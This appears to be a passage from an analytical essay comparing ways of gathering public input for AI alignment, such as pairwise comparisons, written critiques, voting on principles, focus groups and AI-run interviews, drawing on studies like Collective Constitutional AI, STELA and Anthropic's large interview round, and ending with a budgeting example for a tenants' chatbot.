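The larger graph seems to have come from a language model, because the Meaning Alignment Institute's project list calls it a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". On the grant page for *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowdworkers and an academic paper. The final report on that page contains no results, only a statement that other sources had paid for the project.

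The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* in 2024. According to its model card, the developers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on synthetic conversations, using SFT and DPO. To create these conversations, they used a series of prompts to have a language model work out what was important to attend to in each question and then write a reply. WiseLLama-8B marks the parts of its answers that a value inspired, which makes its reasoning easier to inspect. But the model card doesn't mention interviews, votes or the 2023 graph, reports no evaluation, and says that there is no accompanying paper. The model therefore shows that a chatbot can learn the format of a values card, but not whether a graph built by the public would improve one.

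In a 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues use Moral Graph Elicitation as their main worked example of what they call thick models of value, which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to each other. The method fits this description because it restricts the format of a value and requires a reason for ranking one above another. They contrast thick models with preference rankings and with plain text such as a list of principles. They describe the general approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their open questions include whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, and whether values collected this way can reliably guide AI systems in ways that users would endorse. The 2023 trial left both questions open, and the 2025 paper adds no new data on either.

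In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), Klingefjord prefers Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which describes Claude's character in detail, to the long list of rules that OpenAI wrote for its models. This continues the earlier argument that rules give too little guidance on behaviour, but a company can write such a constitution without a moral graph.

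As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of Moral Graph Elicitation run outside the United States, an independent replication, or an evaluation of a model trained on a graph that people built. None of the posts listed on the Meaning Alignment Institute's website announces a second trial with human participants. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a replication. Five hundred people working 15 minutes each would take about 125 hours, or roughly £1,100 in wages at the £9 an hour that PRISM paid. Adding a second group to read every story in reverse would about double the cost.

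## Choosing between comparisons, written comments, interviews and deliberation

Moral Graph Elicitation needs fifteen minutes for one values card. A rater who spends 90 seconds on each comparison could make ten in that time. The card is more useful than those ten comparisons only if they leave out something important that the developer can use.

### The case against bare comparisons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it only orders two options. That ordering might reflect what a person is inclined to choose, what they like, or what they judge best overall. People construct their preferences from reasons, using thicker concepts such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate. A developer who knows the ordering but not the reasons can't tell how the person would choose in a new case.

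For example, the participant who preferred GPT-4's reply about the South African president might have liked it for naming the right person or for warning that political positions can change, and the recorded choice doesn't show which. If the next question is about the capital of Australia, someone who wants accuracy will be happy with "Canberra", while someone who wants caution might prefer a reply that also suggests checking a recent source.

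Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always rank their options. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, an extra £10 a year in the second country would make moving the better choice, but it wouldn't. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this because it gives each reply a single number, so one of any two replies must score higher or they must tie.

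They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. A comparison records only the decision. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that comparisons don't let raters separate what they like from what they think is good for the public. A rater might enjoy a flattering reply and still think chatbots shouldn't flatter people.

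Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Raters who work alone can't negotiate standards because they never hear each other's reasons.

### Why developers keep using comparisons

A single choice reveals little about a rater's reasons, but a large set of choices can reveal a good deal. If raters prefer the correct answer "Canberra" to a wrong answer full of warnings, and don't care whether a correct answer carries a warning, the reward model can learn that accuracy matters more than caution. Reward models often start as language models, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. But accuracy and caution have to vary separately in the candidate replies. If every accurate reply is also cautious,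 no number of choices will show which quality raters prefer.

Comparisons are also easy to train on. A click can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, while someone has to translate an interview into a form that training can use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact, and want any replacement to be compact too.

Another advantage of comparisons is that they are concrete. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but a developer needs to know what people will accept when an honest reply hurts. People's statements can also differ from their behaviour. In interviews that Anthropic (2025) ran with professionals, 65% described AI's main role as working with them on tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. Both results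 could be accurate, since one is a share of people and the other a share of tasks, the samples may differ, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat. Still, the gap is a reason not to substitute statements for choices. Choices can mislead too, as when PRISM participants picked false replies because they missed the errors.

### Written comments and rubrics

The simplest addition to a comparison is a written critique, in which a rater says what is wrong with a reply. To train on it, a developer can have a language model revise the reply using the critique, then record the revision as preferred and the original as rejected. Suppose both replies about South Africa's president had named Zuma. A comparison would reward whichever wrong reply read better, while the comment "It's Ramaphosa" would lead to a correct one.

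The rewriting model may also make changes nobody asked for. If it adds two sentences of background, training on the pair will teach the chatbot to write longer answers as well as to name the right president. The developer could catch this by showing the new version to the person who wrote the critique.

Comments can also help a developer revise its general rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored a rubric (a list of criteria for judging a reply) and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI generated three of the replies to cover a realistic range of opinion, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

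OpenAI used the answers to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. GPT-5 Thinking was given the Spec and ranked the same replies, and its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The ranking model's 80% agreement with participants is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data related to human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants nearly as often without being given the Spec. A developer should test this by running the model with and without the Spec.

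The researchers turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the reasoning model missed, but one person can't read the answers of a much larger group. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

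### Letting the public vote on principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a trial in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, had the public choose a model's principles. CIP thought written principles would be easier for the public to understand and influence than older training methods. The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, except that they all had to have read about or discussed generative AI. The trial worked as follows:

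1. Participants voted on short statements on Pol.is, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. CIP removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
3. The researchers took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
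4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between replies.
5. A model applied the instructions to pairs of replies, and its choices became training data.

To measure support, an algorithm sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was then

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

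In the data before cleaning, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95% of A and 50% of B supported a statement, it would have 79% support overall but score 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That criticism is unfair for the two large groups, since either one can block a statement, but it is reasonable for smaller minorities. If 5% of each group object and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.95² = 0.90 and the statement passes easily.

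Some statements probably passed or failed by chance, because the median score was 0.70, just under the cut-off, and the 275 statements averaged at most 139 votes each. If 85% of each group agree, the score is 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.05. Developers also can't use the consensus rule to settle divisive questions. Both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare failed.

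### Whether the public's principles made a better model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one standard and one based on principles the public had voted on. Paid raters, who were not the voters, talked to two models at a time and chose the replies they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The two models were about equally helpful, with Elo scores of 6 for the public model and 8 for the standard one. On harmlessness, they scored 0 and 22, a gap that Huang and colleagues call "only just statistically significant". The usual Elo formula implies that the standard model would win about 53% of harmlessness comparisons. The results table labels this row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but the text treats a higher score as better. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier account of the trial, reported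 no significant difference on either measure.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with one of the larger improvements on disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

The public's principles reduced the model's bias without making it less capable, but raters didn't prefer the resulting model. The participants never judged it, so the trial can't show whether they got the model they asked for. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle.

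Both models still learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, collected as comparisons, while the constitutions guided training on prompts meant to test harmlessness. Anthropic thinks using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

In PRISM-X, participants chose the personalised model trained on comparisons more often than the one given a written description of them, although better descriptions might have narrowed the gap. Moral Graph Elicitation has not been tested this way, and the main evidence for it is participants' satisfaction.

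### Focus groups

Participants in Anthropic's trial voted on statements without discussing them. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project that included group discussion. Its 44 participants were Americans from four historically marginalised groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each person spent about 30 minutes rating sample chatbot conversations, joined a 90-minute video discussion with a professional moderator, then rated the samples again. They received $150 each. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

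The discussions provided context that ratings lack. In one sample, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry meant they were no longer eligible for a scholarship. Participants worried that this would discourage someone from studying, and one wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't judge and refer the user to someone who could.

A developer could give such rules to raters as guidelines or to a model as a constitution. Bergman and colleagues compared the content of the STELA rules with that of the rules behind Claude and Llama 2. About 21% of the STELA rules' classifications concerned impartiality, compared with none for the other two sets. Harmlessness accounted for 11% of classifications for STELA, 31% for Claude and 73% for Llama 2. Bergman and colleagues did not train a model, and they leave open whether community rules prevent harm better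 than developers' rules do.

The choice of samples may explain part of this difference. The conversations were about offensive speech toward the four groups, and the researchers left out the most toxic conversations. Participants therefore had little reason to propose a rule about weapons, which Llama 2's rules cover.

### Interviews by a language model

Chatbots can interview far more people than a human moderator can. Anthropic's first trial of its interviewing tool covered 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Researchers planned the questions with the tool, a version of Claude. It then held 10- to 15-minute interviews, adapting its questions to the answers, and helped analyse the transcripts.

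Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a much larger round. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did, in 70 languages.

In interviews conducted by Claude, follow-up questions changed what people said they wanted. Many began with productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, they talked about things like time with their families. Family time may have been the deeper wish, or people may have mentioned it because the question asked for something beyond their first answer, and few people would reply that they only wanted to get more done. Anthropic could test this by leaving out the follow-up for a random half of participants and then asking everyone to rank the same list of hopes.

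The interviewer was also Claude, the company's own product. One participant, describing a strained friendship, told it, "I talked more with you [Claude] then." People may speak more favorably about Claude when Claude is interviewing them.

Even 80,508 interviews can't show how common a view is among the public, because the participants were Claude users who accepted an invitation. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. In the interviews, 22% raised concerns about jobs and the economy. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the populations differed and interviewees answered in their own words. The survey is much better evidence of how many Americans hold this fear, but the interviews are more useful for learning why people hold it.

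Anthropic says insights from the interviews "help shape how we build Claude", which is a less direct use than training on them. People's hopes about work and family can help a developer choose topics, write prompts and draft principles, but they don't show which of two replies is better.

### How answers change on the way to the model

When people answer in words, someone has to interpret them. Huang and colleagues tried to alter statements as little as possible, but they changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Any civil reply satisfies the original statement, while the new wording favours the more deferential of two civil replies. In STELA, one participant's complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a provisional rule against being rude or judgemental, but the same person might want a chatbot to judge a user who is planning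 a fraud. To catch such changes, developers can show participants the final wording, along with a reply it would favour and one it would reject.

Sorting answers into categories also requires judgment. In the 81,000 interviews, Claude assigned each person's main hope to a single category. Someone who wants AI to handle e-mail so that they can leave work on time could fit under professional excellence, life management or time freedom. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* let a model develop its own categories for PRISM's written instructions. The categories were useful at first but became too broad or redundant as the model read more answers. A developer should have two people independently code a sample before relying on a model for the rest, and publish how often the two agreed.

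Longer tasks can also drive away busy people. Suppose half the population is busy, and 70% of busy people prefer short replies, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 55% prefer short replies. If 30% of the busy people and 60% of the others finish an interview, only a third of those who finish are busy, and 50% of those who finish prefer short replies. A short comparison task that both groups finish at the same rate would give the correct 55%.

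Less articulate people may finish the task and still have less influence on the results. A researcher might find five ideas in one person's transcript and only one in another's, whereas two people who each complete ten comparisons both make ten choices. Counting each person once per idea doesn't solve this, because the talkative person still contributes to more ideas. The developer can reduce the problem by afterwards asking everyone a closed question that lists all the ideas.

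### Matching the method to the question

| Purpose | Type of question | Budget | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model or compare two chatbots | Which reply is better? | A minute or two per answer, thousands of answers | Comparisons |
| Correct faults that all the candidates share | What is wrong with this reply? | A few extra minutes per answer | Written critiques |
| Check existing rules against people's judgments | How do you rank these replies, and why? | Several prompts per person, plus staff time to interpret the answers | Rankings with reasons and rubrics |
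| Find principles with broad support | Do you agree that AI should do this? | About 30 quick votes per person, hundreds of people | Voting on statements |
| Understand harm to a particular community | When does a reply go wrong, and for whom? | About two hours per person, a few dozen people | Focus groups |
| Discover needs the developer hasn't thought of | What do you want, and why? | 10 to 30 minutes per person | Interviews |
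| Estimate how common a view is | Which of these do you want or fear? | A few minutes per person, a large representative sample | An ordinary survey |

Consider a charity that is building a chatbot to advise tenants and can pay for 300 hours of participants' time. Housing lawyers will check the facts, so the charity wants to learn what kind of reply tenants find useful. It could spend everything on 600 half-hour interviews, or on 9,000 comparisons at two minutes each. A mixture would serve it better:

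1. Staff interview 40 tenants for half an hour each (20 hours). They might learn, for instance, that tenants want to know what to do today before they read about the law. Staff use the answers to word the question, vary the candidate replies and draft a few principles, which they check with the interviewees at the end of the half hour.
2. Another 400 tenants make 15 comparisons each (200 hours). A random tenth of the 6,000 choices also ask for a written reason, at about a minute each (10 hours).
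3. The charity trains two models. One learns from all 6,000 comparisons. The other learns from 5,400 of them and from a language model's judgments based on the interview principles. The 600 missing comparisons took 20 hours, the same as the interviews, so both models use equal amounts of participants' time.
4. A further 140 tenants make 15 blind choices each between the two models' replies (70 hours).

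The last step gives 2,100 choices. If choices by the same tenant have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4 and the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. If the model with the principles wins 55% of the choices, the charity has good evidence that it learned more from the interviews than from the extra comparisons. A result near 50% would suggest keeping the interviews for writing the question and choosing the replies, and leaving the principles out of training.
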